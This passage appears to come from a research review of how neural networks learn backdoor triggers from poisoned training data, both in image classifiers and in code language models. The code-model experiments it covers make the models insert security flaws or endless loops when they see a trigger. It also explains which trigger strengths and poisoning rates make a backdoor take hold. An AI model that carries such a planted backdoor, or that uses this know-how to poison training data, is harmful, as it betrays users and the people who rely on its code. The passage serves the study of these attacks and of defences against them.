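For ResNet-18 with 5% poison and ten epochs, θ is 0.9955 at *h* = 0.01. The tangent is about 141, so the loss on triggered test images fell by about 1.4. At *h* = 0.1, θ is 0.9872 and the loss fell by about 5.0. At *h* = 1, θ is 0.9026 and the loss fell by about 6.5. A tenth of the normal weight produces about 77% of the full drop, which Cinà and colleagues would count as fast learning.

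Yet even at full weight, the network gives the attacker's label to only 42% of triggered images. The loss can fall a long way without changing the network's answer. Suppose the network at first gives the attacker's class a probability of 0.0005, which is a loss of 7.6. If the poisoned data raises this probability to 0.3, the loss falls by 6.4 to 1.2, but the attack still fails if the true class has a probability of 0.7. Much of the early fall in a backdoor learning curve may come from changes like this, which leave the attacker's class less likely than the true one.

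The attack was also harder than the usual one because each class's target was the next class on the list. The poisoned examples therefore had ten different labels instead of the single shared label that makes the poisoned loss fall quickly early in training.

For deep networks, θ does not reliably indicate vulnerability. Tripling the poison raised ResNet-18's attack success from 42% to 88% after ten epochs, but θ at *h* = 0.01 was 0.9955 in both cases. At *h* = 1, θ was higher for a ResNet-18 with a success rate of 53% (0.9281) than for one with 88% (0.9189). Two of the values for ResNet-50 also look like misprints, because they imply that the loss fell by about 22 and 44 at β = 0.2 but by only 8 and 11 at β = 1.

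### Why the slope is unstable in deep networks

The slope formula assumes that training has found the minimum of the objective and that the objective curves upward in every direction around it. Convex classifiers with regularisation meet these conditions, but deep networks generally do not. Koh and Liang note that if training stops early or the objective is non-convex, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, so the loss curves downward in some directions.

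Inverting the Hessian makes this worse. A curvature of 0.01 becomes a factor of 100, and one of 0.0001 becomes 10,000. If a small error turns 0.0001 into −0.0001, the factor becomes −10,000 and that direction's contribution to the slope changes sign. Nearly flat directions, where the curvature estimate is least certain, can therefore dominate the result.

Koh and Liang replaced the objective with a convex approximation around the trained parameters and still got useful estimates. However, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their quality also depended on the regularisation and the choice of test image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, consider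 the proposed explanation for these errors unclear and re-examine how researchers validate the estimates.

Comparing two trained networks avoids the Hessian, but the training runs can differ by chance, for example in the order of the batches, and dividing by *h* = 0.01 multiplies any such difference by 100. A larger *h* reduces this noise, but the estimate then describes the average slope over a stretch of the curve rather than the slope at β = 0. For ResNet-18 in the example above, the estimated steepness was 141 at *h* = 0.01 and 6.5 at *h* = 1.

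### An easy task that adds complexity

Li and colleagues call the backdoor "a much easier task" than the clean one. Cinà and colleagues compare a classifier that does both tasks with one that does only the clean task, and they conclude that a classifier has to become more complex to learn a backdoor, unless it is already complex. These claims can both be true because even an easy second task can require extra complexity.

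In a dirty-label attack, the patch must also outweigh the evidence for the true class, because a triggered 7 still looks like a 7. Suppose a linear classifier gives a typical 7 a score of +3, where positive scores mean "7", and that a secure "1" needs a score of −1. The patch must then contribute −4. If it consists of nine white pixels with a value of 1, each needs a weight of about −0.44, which adds about 1.8 to ‖*w*‖². With 36 white pixels, each needs a weight of only about −0.11, which adds about 0.44.

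The rule "patch means 1" is very simple in both cases, but the classifier needs larger weights to apply it. When λ is large, the penalty for those weights can outweigh the benefit of fitting the poisoned examples. A larger patch reduces the penalty, which is consistent with Cinà and colleagues' finding that the range of safe settings is narrower for larger triggers.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a related result. If a linear classifier can separate the clean data with a *margin* of *r*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, then the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side has length 1/*r*. With that vector, a trigger of length at most *r* can shift the score by at most (1/*r*) · *r* = 1. But an image with a score of +1 needs a shift of at least 2 to reach −1, so a weight vector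 that fits both the clean and the poisoned examples must be at least twice as long.

This does not guarantee that the attack fails, because a classifier could misclassify some clean examples to fit the poisoned ones. Manoj and Blum present it as a way to detect poisoning, since a learner who expects a perfect fit within a given length will not find one.

More generally, they describe a backdoored model as "two classifiers in one" and define the *memorization capacity* that it needs. This is the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. A linear model can have spare capacity because of directions that the clean data never uses, like the black corners in MNIST. With enough of these directions, even a random one will work as a trigger. The theory concerns whether a suitable classifier exists, not how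 soon training finds it.

A model with spare capacity can thus learn a trigger easily, and deep image classifiers usually have plenty. When capacity is scarce, a model can learn the harder task at the expense of the easier one. In the linear experiments where only 10% of the training examples were poisoned, strongly regularised classifiers learned the clean task but largely failed to learn the backdoor.

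The order of learning can also change when a network starts with most of the clean task already learned. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-18 with 5% poison, and after ten epochs its clean accuracy was 96% but its attack success rate was only 42%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was higher than the clean accuracy after ten epochs. The two studies also used different attacks and poisoning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training.

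## Why does gradient descent fit the trigger first?

Spare capacity explains why a network can learn a trigger, but not why it learns it in the first few epochs. The timing depends on how gradient descent combines the influence of many examples and on how much the trigger stands out in the images that contain it.

### Gradients that point the same way

Each training example pushes the parameters in the direction that would lower its own loss, and gradient descent follows the combined push. Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set by adding the same patch to 500 images and labeling them "airplane". The part of the push that comes from the patch is about the same for all 500 images, so if each part has a length of 1, their sum has a length of about 500. If these parts pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and their sum would have a length of about √500,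 or 22.

At this rate, only about every second batch of 50 images contains a poisoned image, so the pushes add up mainly over successive steps rather than within one.

The gradients from clean images also align to some extent. Two photographs of trucks, for example, both show wheels, though at different angles and sizes. If the average cosine between two clean gradients were only 0.01, the 49,500 clean images would together give a push of about 5,000, ten times the trigger's. But that push is spread over the whole clean task, with ten classes and many features in each, while the trigger's push of 500 goes entirely toward one rule. Working out which is learned first therefore requires comparing the trigger with single clean features.

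Identical gradients from the poisoned images also can't fully explain why the network learns the trigger first. In the dynamic attack, the trigger differs from image to image, yet Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The gradients can only agree if the network responds to something the different triggers have in common.

### How fast a linear model learns a feature

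A linear model is simple enough to calculate the speed exactly. It multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results to predict a label *y*. Suppose that all weights start at zero, that gradient descent minimises half the average squared error, and that the features are uncorrelated. Each weight then changes independently of the others:

d*w*/d*t* = *c* − λ*w*

Here *c* is the average of *x* · *y*, which is large if the feature goes with the label. The symbol λ, which stood for regularisation strength in the previous section, is now the average of *x*², the feature's *mean square*. Time *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The solution is

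*w*(*t*) = (*c*/λ) · (1 − e^(−λ*t*))

The weight approaches *c*/λ and is 95% of the way there by about *t* = 3/λ, so a feature with a larger mean square gets close to its final weight sooner.

A trigger that has strength α in a share π of the images, and is absent from the rest, has a mean square of πα². The following numbers are invented for illustration:

| Feature | Mean square λ | Time to reach 95% |
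|---|---|---|
| Trigger in 1% of images, strength 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Trigger in 10% of images, strength 1 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Clean feature | 0.05 | 60 |
| Trigger in 1% of images, strength 1 | 0.01 | 300 |

A rare trigger must be strong to be learned first. At a poisoning rate of 1%, gradient descent fits the trigger before this clean feature only if the trigger's strength is above √5, or about 2.2. The same product of frequency and squared size determined the slope of the backdoor learning curve in the example of the patch in the black corner of an MNIST image.

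A trigger can be strong because it covers a large area or because it is bright. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32×32 pixels in three colours). Changing all of them by 0.1 gives a squared size of about 31, while changing the 27 values of a 3×3 patch by 1 gives 27. By this measure, a faint overlay like Blend's can be as strong as a small bright patch.

The model fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the loss on poisoned examples falls faster when the poisoning rate is higher or the trigger is more visible. But it is much simpler than real networks, which learn their own features during training and usually minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error.

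It also leaves out that poisoned images still show their true class. Suppose the two labels are +1 and −1, and the attacker has relabelled images from −1 to +1. Before the model has learned the clean task, the trigger only needs to contribute +1 to the prediction. Once the clean features contribute −1, the trigger has to contribute +2. A strong trigger's contribution can grow quickly enough to keep the poisoned loss low. With a weak trigger, the poisoned loss should first rise as the model learns to recognise the true class, and fall only later.

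### One label and no exceptions

Poisoned images push the network's response to the trigger in the same direction only if they have the same label. With cross-entropy loss, an example pushes each class's score by the label (1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others) minus the network's probability for that class. With ten classes, each probability is about 0.1 at the start of training, so a triggered image labelled "airplane" pushes the airplane score up by about 0.9 and each other score down by about 0.1.

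If the attacker instead spread the labels evenly over all ten classes, each class's score would get one upward push of 0.9 for every nine downward pushes of 0.1. These pushes cancel, so the network would learn nothing from the patch alone. When each class's target is the next class on the list, the network has to recognise the true class before it can use the patch. This is why the poisoned loss falls rapidly early in training only when all poisoned examples share a target class.

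Exceptions would weaken the push too. If a fifth of the triggered images had other labels, the average push on the airplane score would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. A network relying only on the trigger also couldn't bring the average loss on these images below about 0.5. Clean features usually have such exceptions. Wings, for example, appear on both airplanes and birds. In the standard attack, every image with the patch is labeled "airplane".

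### A network that builds its own features

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) works out the order of learning for a small network whose internal features change during training. Each image consists of separate patches, one of which contains one of *K* equally common features that indicate the class. The attacker takes a share π of the images, all from the non-target class, replaces a background patch in each with the trigger, and changes their labels to the target class.

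The network has two layers, and gradient descent changes only the first. In the first layer, a unit's output grows with the cube of its input when the input is small. The push on a unit then depends on the square of its current response *g* to a feature:

d*g*/d*t* = *r* · *g*²

Growth is slow at first and then accelerates, unlike in the linear model, where it is fastest at the start. The response becomes large at about *t* = 1/(*r* · *g*₀), where *g*₀ is the response of the untrained network. For the trigger, *r* is proportional to π times the square of its strength, and *g*₀ is proportional to its strength. The learning time therefore falls with the cube of the strength, and the network fits the trigger first if

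(trigger strength / feature strength)³ ≫ 1 / (π*K*)

With a poisoning rate of 1% and ten clean features, the right-hand side is 10, so the trigger and a clean feature take equally long to learn when the trigger is about 2.2 times as strong. In the linear model, where strength is only squared, the ratio is about 3.2. A larger *K* lowers both ratios because each clean feature then appears in fewer images. With 100 clean features, each is as common as a trigger in 1% of the images.

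The derivation assumes no noise, little overlap between the trigger and the clean features, and few poisoned images. These assumptions let Li and Liu ignore how training on poisoned images pushes the network away from the features of their true class. The cube comes from their choice of activation function, so the exponent may differ in ordinary networks. Still, their result addresses both learning time and a feature that appears in only some of the images, while most general theories of what networks prefer to learn leave out one or both.

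### Why triggers carry over from one picture to another

The pushes add up only if training on a triggered frog also changes the network's output for triggered trucks. We can study this with a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The *neural tangent kernel* of a network is the dot product of the gradients of its output for two inputs, so it measures how much training on one image changes the output for another. In an extremely wide network, this kernel stays almost constant during training because the internal features hardly change. Researchers call this the *lazy regime*. The network then behaves like the linear model above, with a separate learning speed for each pattern in the data.

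Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, calculate how one poisoned example changes the final prediction for a triggered test image in kernel regression. Let *p* and *a* be the parts of the poisoned and the test image, as the kernel represents them, that the clean data leave undetermined. The change is

(*p* · *a* / ‖*p*‖²) · (attacker's label − clean model's prediction for the poisoned image)

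If the trigger leaves the same remainder in both images, the fraction is 1 and the poisoned example alone determines the prediction. This happens, for example, with a patch in the black corner of an MNIST image.

Whether the remainders match depends on the kernel. In a toy example, Hayase and Oh placed clean points in two long rows, one for each class, and added a single poisoned point. With the neural tangent kernel, the trigger flipped the prediction for every test point in the row, however far it was from the poisoned one. With the Laplace kernel, under which similarity falls off quickly with distance, the trigger flipped only one prediction. They conclude that networks are vulnerable partly because distant examples influence each other.

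This result describes the finished model, not learning speed. It implies that even a single example of a rare feature can be enough for the model to fit it, but not that the model fits it early. The lazy regime is also only an approximation. Hayase and Oh found that the kernel of an untrained network poorly predicted how a real network responds to poisoned data, and that the kernel of a network already trained on clean data predicted this much better.

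*Eigenfunctions* are the patterns that a kernel method learns, each at its own speed. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) links the fastest ones to *shortcuts*, features that predict the training labels but fail elsewhere. But a network doesn't always learn a shortcut before the true label. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds, the network learned one shortcut label faster than the true label early in training, but another more slowly.

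### Is the trigger first because it is simple?

A common explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the two classes as well as that feature allows. They prove that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on data with a feature that needs only one straight piece and another that needs more, it relies almost entirely on the simpler feature, even though either would be sufficient.

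Another test used images made by stacking an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always paired the digit 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other always paired 1 with a truck. Four standard networks learned to classify the images perfectly from the digit alone. Replacing the photograph with one from the other class did not change their answers, even though a network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

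In another test, on artificial data, networks preferred a simple feature that was right 95% of the time to complex ones that were always right. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) returned to the stacked images and used a modified form of gradient descent to get networks to extract more information from the photographs. Networks therefore neglect the photographs because of ordinary training, not because they are unable to learn more from them.

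A fixed patch is surely simpler than the difference between a cat and a dog. But in these experiments, the simple feature was in every image. Once the networks had learned the digits, their loss was almost zero, which left almost no gradient for learning anything else. Learning a trigger that appears in 10% of the images doesn't reduce the loss on the other 90%, so the network still has to learn the clean task. Simplicity bias could explain why the network fits the poisoned images using the patch rather than something more complicated. But Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't include how common or visible a feature is, and both affect how fast the poisoned loss falls.

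Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that such arguments tend to mix. A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label, and its *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They varied these properties independently in artificial datasets with two features. To make a feature more available, they multiplied it by a larger number, which is the same as increasing α in the linear model. If the less predictive feature was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the other feature. They found the same effect in ResNet-18 with images of a circle and a square, where the more available feature was the colour of the larger shape.

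Availability describes triggers well, but predictivity does not, because Hermann and colleagues calculate it over all examples. Suppose a dataset has equally many images in classes A and B, and an attacker takes 10% of the images, all from B, adds a patch to them and relabels them A. The rule "A if there is a patch, otherwise B" is right for the 10% with the patch and the 40% still labeled B. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, no better than chance, even though every image with the patch is labeled A. A measure suited to rare features would have to count only the images that contain them.

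Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models had little bias towards the more available feature, but that adding a single non-linear hidden layer was enough to cause a bias. This is consistent with the linear calculation above, because they measured which feature the trained model relied on, and a linear model can learn a strong feature sooner without giving it too much influence in the end. For the same reason, a trained network's greater reliance on one feature is only indirect evidence that it learned that feature first.

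Researchers also disagree on what makes a feature simple or available. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing definitions. Some researchers call a feature simple if it varies slowly across the input, others if a linear classifier can read it from an untrained network, and others if a short computer program can describe it. These definitions could rank a faint wave, a small patch and a change of visual style differently. Saying that the network learns the trigger first because the trigger is simple therefore explains little without a measure of simplicity that does not depend on learning speed.

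Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider whether one theory could unite the different kinds of simplicity bias. They raise the possibility that networks really favour patterns that occur unusually often in the training data. A trigger in only 1% of the images can still be unusually frequent if one counts exact repeats. In CIFAR-10, the same patch appears in 500 images, so its exact pixels recur far more often than those of any one frog, even though there are 5,000 images of frogs.

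### When the clean task competes for the same examples

Learning one feature can leave less gradient for another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect. In the paper's setting, every example in a class has one feature, and only some also have a second. Once the network learns the common feature, it classifies all the examples correctly. Little loss then remains to drive learning of the rarer feature, so the network learns it slowly.

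In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) analyse this effect for cross-entropy in the lazy regime. They prove that if two features overlap in the examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They define a feature's strength by both its size and how common it is. For a feature that appears with size α in *m* examples and doesn't overlap with others, the squared strength is *m*α², which is the linear model's πα² multiplied by the size of the dataset.

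If we ignored the labels, this theory would suggest that clean features starve a rare trigger of gradient. They probably do in a clean-label attack, because the network can fit the poisoned airplane images by learning what airplanes look like. The label-consistent attack reduces this effect by making those images hard to recognise.

In a dirty-label attack, the effect is the opposite. As the network learns what frogs look like, it becomes more confident that a poisoned frog is not an airplane. This raises the loss on that image and strengthens the gradient toward learning the patch. Li and Liu make a similar point about late training, when clean images have a low loss and barely change the parameters, while poisoned images keep changing them until the trigger outweighs the features of the true class. The wrong labels therefore help the network learn the trigger even if it doesn't learn the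 trigger first.

Starvation also affects the clean task, but only within the poisoned images. Once the network has learned the trigger, it learns little about frogs or trucks from those images. It can still learn the clean task from the clean images, which don't contain the trigger. In the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, every example contained the digit, so there were no clean images to learn from.

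### How much data a rule needs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A learner has to describe its model and then correct the model's errors. For *N* examples, it chooses the model that minimises

description length of the model + *N* · average extra cost per label

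An imperfect model needs more bits per label than a perfect one. A complex model is worthwhile only if there are enough examples for its better predictions to make up for its longer description. Marty and colleagues estimate the description length from how quickly a network learns the rule as they give it more data, so a rule counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

Experiments on coloured MNIST digits with a small added watermark tested the theory. The label depended on the digit, but the colour and the watermark could also help to predict it. For each setting, the theory predicted the dataset size at which a network should switch from one feature to another. These predictions closely matched the sizes at which trained networks actually switched, with a correlation of 0.976. When there were more watermark patterns to learn, networks needed more data before they relied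 on the watermark.

Marty and colleagues do not discuss backdoors, but their formula can be applied to a rare trigger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rule "patch means airplane" takes 100 bits to describe and a good clean classifier takes 50,000. With ten equally likely classes, a label takes about 3.3 bits to encode without a model. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the patch rule saves 3.3 bits on every hundredth image, so it saves more bits than it takes to describe after about 3,000 images. The clean classifier saves at most 3.3 bits on almost every image and needs about 15,000 images to reach that point, so the patch rule comes first.

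At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the patch rule alone would need about 30,000 images, so the clean classifier comes first. But that classifier makes the wrong labels less probable, so they take more bits to encode. If it gives "airplane" a probability of one in a thousand for a frog, the label on a poisoned frog takes about 10 bits. The 15 poisoned images among the first 15,000 then take about 150 bits, more than the 100 bits for the patch rule, so the rule becomes worthwhile almost at once. In a clean-label attack, by contrast, a good clean classifier already predicts the labels of the poisoned images, so the patch rule saves almost no bits.

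The theory thus makes clear predictions about how dataset size affects the learning of a rare feature, but not about the effect of training time. A network trained on the same 50,000 images for 100 epochs gets no new data after the first epoch. Marty and colleagues' results therefore support the idea that easily learned rules prevail when data is scarce, but they don't show that a network learns the same rules in the same order during a single training run.

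### Measuring the gradients during training

Wu and colleagues looked for direct evidence of these mechanisms. On CIFAR-10 they recorded three quantities at each epoch, separately for poisoned and clean training images:

- The size of the average gradient.
- The *gradient signal-to-noise ratio*, which compares the average gradient with how much the gradients vary from example to example. It is high when the examples push in the same direction.
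- The number of *forgetting events*, in which the network classifies an example correctly at one epoch and incorrectly at the next.

The gradients of the poisoned images were "significantly larger" than those of the clean ones, and their signal-to-noise ratio stayed higher for a long time. The network rarely forgot a poisoned image once it had learned it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the poisoned images are easier to learn because their characteristics are uniform.

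The signal-to-noise ratio is the most relevant of the three. A gradient could be large simply because the network's prediction disagrees with the label, which would happen with any mislabelled image, with or without a trigger. But mislabelled images without a trigger share no feature that explains their labels, so their gradients should agree much less. A set of such images would have made a useful control.

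However, Wu and colleagues also report that with more poisoned images or a stronger trigger, the gradients of the poisoned images were smaller and had a lower signal-to-noise ratio. They suggest that the network learns these images more easily, so the images influence training less. This seems to conflict with their first conclusion. If large, consistent gradients make the network learn the trigger quickly, the triggers it learns fastest should have the largest and most consistent gradients.

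The two findings can both be true if the gradients from poisoned images are large only briefly. An image produces almost no gradient once the network classifies it correctly with high confidence. With a strong trigger, most poisoned images reach that point within an epoch or two. The remaining gradient comes from the few that the network still gets wrong, which may have little in common. With a weaker trigger, the network is still learning from most of the poisoned images at later epochs, so their gradients remain larger and more consistent.

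If this reading is right, measuring the signal-to-noise ratio once per epoch is too infrequent to test the explanation. An epoch can take 1,000 steps, so much of the learning may be over before the second measurement. A better test would record the ratio every few steps during the first epoch and check whether it is higher for the triggers that the network goes on to learn fastest.

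## When is the trigger not learned first?

If a network learns a trigger early because the trigger is common, strong and tied to one label, it should learn a rare or faint trigger late. It should also learn the trigger slowly when the poisoned images have another feature that predicts their label. Several experiments with image classifiers fit this. In language models, however, researchers have said that triggers are normally learned late, and the reason is less clear.

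### Exceptions in image classifiers

The label-consistent attack puts a patch on hard-to-recognise images of the target class. Wu and colleagues applied anti-backdoor learning to this attack on CIFAR-10, using the loss early in training to pick out 500 suspicious images. All 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%.

At the 5% poisoning rate, 500 randomly chosen images would include about 25 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images clearly did not have the lowest losses. But their average loss may still have been below the clean average, because the easiest 1% of the 47,500 clean images would be almost enough to fill the selection.

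The jump from none to all probably reflects how much of the target class the attacker poisoned. If the rate is a share of the whole training set, a 5% rate poisons half of the target class's 5,000 images and a 10% rate poisons all of them. Another measurement by Wu and colleagues supports this reading. The backdoored network correctly classified 99% of a set of clean training images at the 5% rate but only 92% at the 10% rate, which is close to the 90% we would expect if it no longer recognised the target class without the patch.

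At 5% poisoning, the network can still learn the target class from 2,500 ordinary images. What it learns from them also lowers the loss on the poisoned images, which leaves less gradient for learning the patch. At 10%, every image of the class has the patch, and the attacker has made the rest of each image hard to learn from. The 5% result is therefore the better guide to clean-label attacks that leave clean accuracy intact.

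BadNets is a different kind of exception. Its poisoned loss sometimes fell more slowly than the clean loss, though the finished network still had a high attack success rate. Wu and colleagues suspect that the patch is too small to withstand data augmentation. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. One common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border around each image, then crops a random 32×32 square. A 3×3 patch in the very corner stays whole in 25 of the 81 possible crops (31%) and disappears completely in 32 (40%).

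A poisoned frog image that has lost its patch is a frog image with the wrong label. If the network gives "airplane" a probability of 0.01 for such an image, the loss is 4.6. With 40% of the poisoned images missing their patches, the average loss over all poisoned images would be about 1.8, even if the network had learned the patch perfectly. Test images normally keep their patches, so the attack success rate would not drop. On this explanation, the slow curve comes from how the loss was measured, and the network may still have learned the patch early. Plotting the loss on the same poisoned images without augmentation would test this.

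Low poisoning rates put the trigger at a disadvantage. In experiments with Blend, Wu and colleagues found that the network forgot poisoned images less often than clean ones only when the poisoning rate and the trigger's visibility were both high enough. At a rate of 0.1%, or 50 images, the gradients of the poisoned images were still large and consistent, but there were too few poisoned images to dominate the updates. This fits the linear model of the previous section, in which a trigger in a tenth as many images takes ten times as long to learn.

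*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* reports that the loss gap also shrinks when the attacker spreads triggered images over several target classes, and that with ten classes the poisoned loss is higher than the clean loss.

Shen and Sanghavi (2019) found that networks fit clean examples before corrupted ones, which disagrees with the curves Li and colleagues published later. The kind of corruption may explain part of the disagreement. Images with random wrong labels have no trigger in common, so the network has to memorise them one by one, while similar-looking images with correct labels pull its answer toward the true class. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes a zig-zag path for hard examples, in which the network's answer first moves toward another class and only later toward the given label. A poisoned image can avoid this detour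 if its trigger is strong enough from the start to outweigh the image's resemblance to clean ones.

### Language models that learn the clean task first

In *Moderate-Fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-Trained Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that pre-trained language models fine-tuned on poisoned data learned the main features of the task first and the triggers only later. The paper's defence tries to keep the model in the early stage by reducing its capacity, the number of epochs or the learning rate.

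Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, found the same order in five pretrained models that write code, which they tracked epoch by epoch on two tasks. In Lyra, the model reads a description and writes Python code that contains a database query. The trigger was a meaningless tag inserted three times into the description, and the attacker's answer contained a security flaw. In Bugs2Fix, the model reads faulty Java code and writes a corrected version. The trigger was a line of Java that does nothing, and the attacker's answer contained an endless loop.

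These experiments differ from the standard image experiments in almost every respect:

| | Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues, Lyra | Yang and colleagues, Bugs2Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Untrained network | Pretrained model | Pretrained model |
| Training examples | 50,000 | 1,600 | 46,680 |
| Poisoned examples | 5,000 (10%) | Up to 80 (5%) | Up to 467 (1%) |
| Output | One of ten classes | Code, about 58 tokens | Code, about 150 tokens |
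| Epochs | 100 | 20 | 2 |

Yang and colleagues measured clean performance with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the model's output overlaps with a reference solution. They counted an attack as successful if the output contained the malicious code. On Lyra, the attack success rate started low and jumped to nearly 90% by the third epoch. The clean BLEU score stayed flat throughout.

The code models learned the backdoor late only in comparison with the clean task, on which they had already reached their final score. With 1,600 examples in batches of 12, an epoch takes about 133 steps, so the backdoor had formed within three epochs, or about 400 steps. If 5% of the data was poisoned, the model had by then processed 80 poisoned examples three times each, or 240 in total. That is far fewer than the 10,000 poisoned images that Li and colleagues' network had processed by the end of its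 second epoch.

The two measures also treat partial learning differently. BLEU gives credit for an answer that is partly right, while an attack counts only if the model writes the whole malicious passage. Suppose that passage has ten tokens and the model produces each with probability *p* once the previous ones are in place. The chance of producing all ten is *p*¹⁰:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole passage |
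|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

At *p* = 0.5, the loss per token is already down to 0.69, but the attack almost never works. Gradual learning can therefore look like a sudden jump, and the backdoor shows up later in the attack success rate than it would in the loss. Li and colleagues compared losses, so their curves are not directly comparable to these. Plotting the loss on the malicious tokens against the loss on clean answers would give a closer match.

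A flat BLEU score is even less informative on Bugs2Fix, because a repair usually changes only a small part of the code, so a model that copied the faulty code would already score well.

### What happens when fine-tuning is limited

If models always learned the clean task first, limiting the fine-tuning should produce a model that does the task well and has no backdoor. Yang and colleagues tested this when they applied the method of Zhu and colleagues to their own models, with 5% poison on Lyra and 1% on Bugs2Fix. Some of the results were:

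| Model and task | Trigger | Clean BLEU, normal | Clean BLEU, limited | Attack success, normal | Attack success, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5p, Lyra | One tag | 75.8 | 72.9 | 98% | 0.6% |
| CodeT5p, Lyra | Three tags | 72.0 | 72.3 | 98% | 70% |
| CodeBERT, Lyra | One tag | 55.8 | 33.7 | 18% | 0% |
| CodeT5, Bugs2Fix | Function name | 71.3 | 73.1 | 99% | 0.2% |
| CodeT5, Bugs2Fix | Line that does nothing | 71.5 | 73.0 | 99% | 93% |
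| CodeGen, Bugs2Fix | Function name | 69.2 | 69.0 | 98% | 94% |

With a single tag, CodeT5p behaved as Zhu and colleagues would predict, doing the clean task almost as well as before and practically ignoring the trigger. With three tags, it learned the backdoor despite the limits. CodeBERT lost the backdoor but also much of its ability to do the clean task, so for this model the limits did not isolate a stage at which it had fully learned the clean task but not the backdoor.

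The two CodeT5 results on Bugs2Fix are the most informative because they use the same model, data and poisoning rate and differ only in the trigger. The attack success rate is 0.2% for the function name and 93% for the line of code. The line of code was also easier to learn from few examples. With 0.1% poison, or 47 examples, normal fine-tuning gave it a success rate of 91%, compared with 0.04% for the function name. As with images, some triggers are much stronger than others, and a model can learn a strong one even with limited training, so language models do not always learn triggers late.

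### Does the loss function delay the trigger?

Yang and colleagues attribute the backdoor to cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the target token. Its derivative is −1/*p*, whose magnitude grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. A malicious target token with a very low probability would therefore have a very large influence on training, and training would increasingly focus on the poisoned examples.

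But training changes *p* only through the token's score, and the push on that score is 1 − *p*, as with the class scores of an image classifier, so it never exceeds 1. A token with *p* = 0.001 gets a push of 0.999, about twice the push at *p* = 0.5, not 500 times. The push is also strongest at the start of training, when the model assigns the malicious code its lowest probability. It could explain why the model learns the backdoor at all, but not why it does so after the clean task.

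Their alternative loss function does provide some evidence about how the backdoor forms. Leaving out a small smoothing term, it replaces *p* for the correct token with

α^*e* · *p* + 1 − α^*e*

where *e* is the epoch and α is slightly below 1. With α = 0.99 and *e* = 1, the push on a token with *p* = 0.5 hardly changes, from 0.50 to 0.49. At *p* = 0.001, it falls from 0.999 to 0.09. The new loss thus mainly weakens learning from tokens that the model considers very unlikely. With it, the attack success rate on Lyra stayed at zero during training, while the clean score remained stable. The backdoor evidently depends on the model learning from such tokens, and a model fine-tuned on ordinary code has every reason to find the malicious ones unlikely.

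### Does pretraining put the clean task ahead?

Pretraining is the obvious explanation for the flat clean score. A model pretrained on a lot of code needs little further training to write a database query, but pretraining hasn't taught it to connect a meaningless tag with a security flaw. The fine-tuned image networks of Cinà and colleagues support this explanation, since after ten epochs they too were better at the clean task than at the backdoor.

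However, a head start on the clean task should also help the model learn the trigger, because most of the remaining gradient then comes from the poisoned examples. Ren splits the influence of one training example on another into the size of the prediction error and the similarity of the network's representations of the two examples. Pretraining leaves the error on poisoned examples large, but learning the trigger could still be slow if the model represents triggered inputs very differently from one another.

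In Yang and colleagues' maps of CodeT5's internal states, inputs with and without the trigger were mixed together before fine-tuning and clearly separated after fine-tuning on poisoned data. This suggests that the pretrained model barely responded to the trigger at first. Ren notes that fine-tuned language models often operate in what he calls the kernel regime, where the similarities the model computes between inputs change slowly, as in the lazy regime of the previous section. A trigger to which the pretrained model barely responds would then remain hard to learn for a while. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the change in CodeT5's internal states shows that at least some of its features adapted during fine-tuning.

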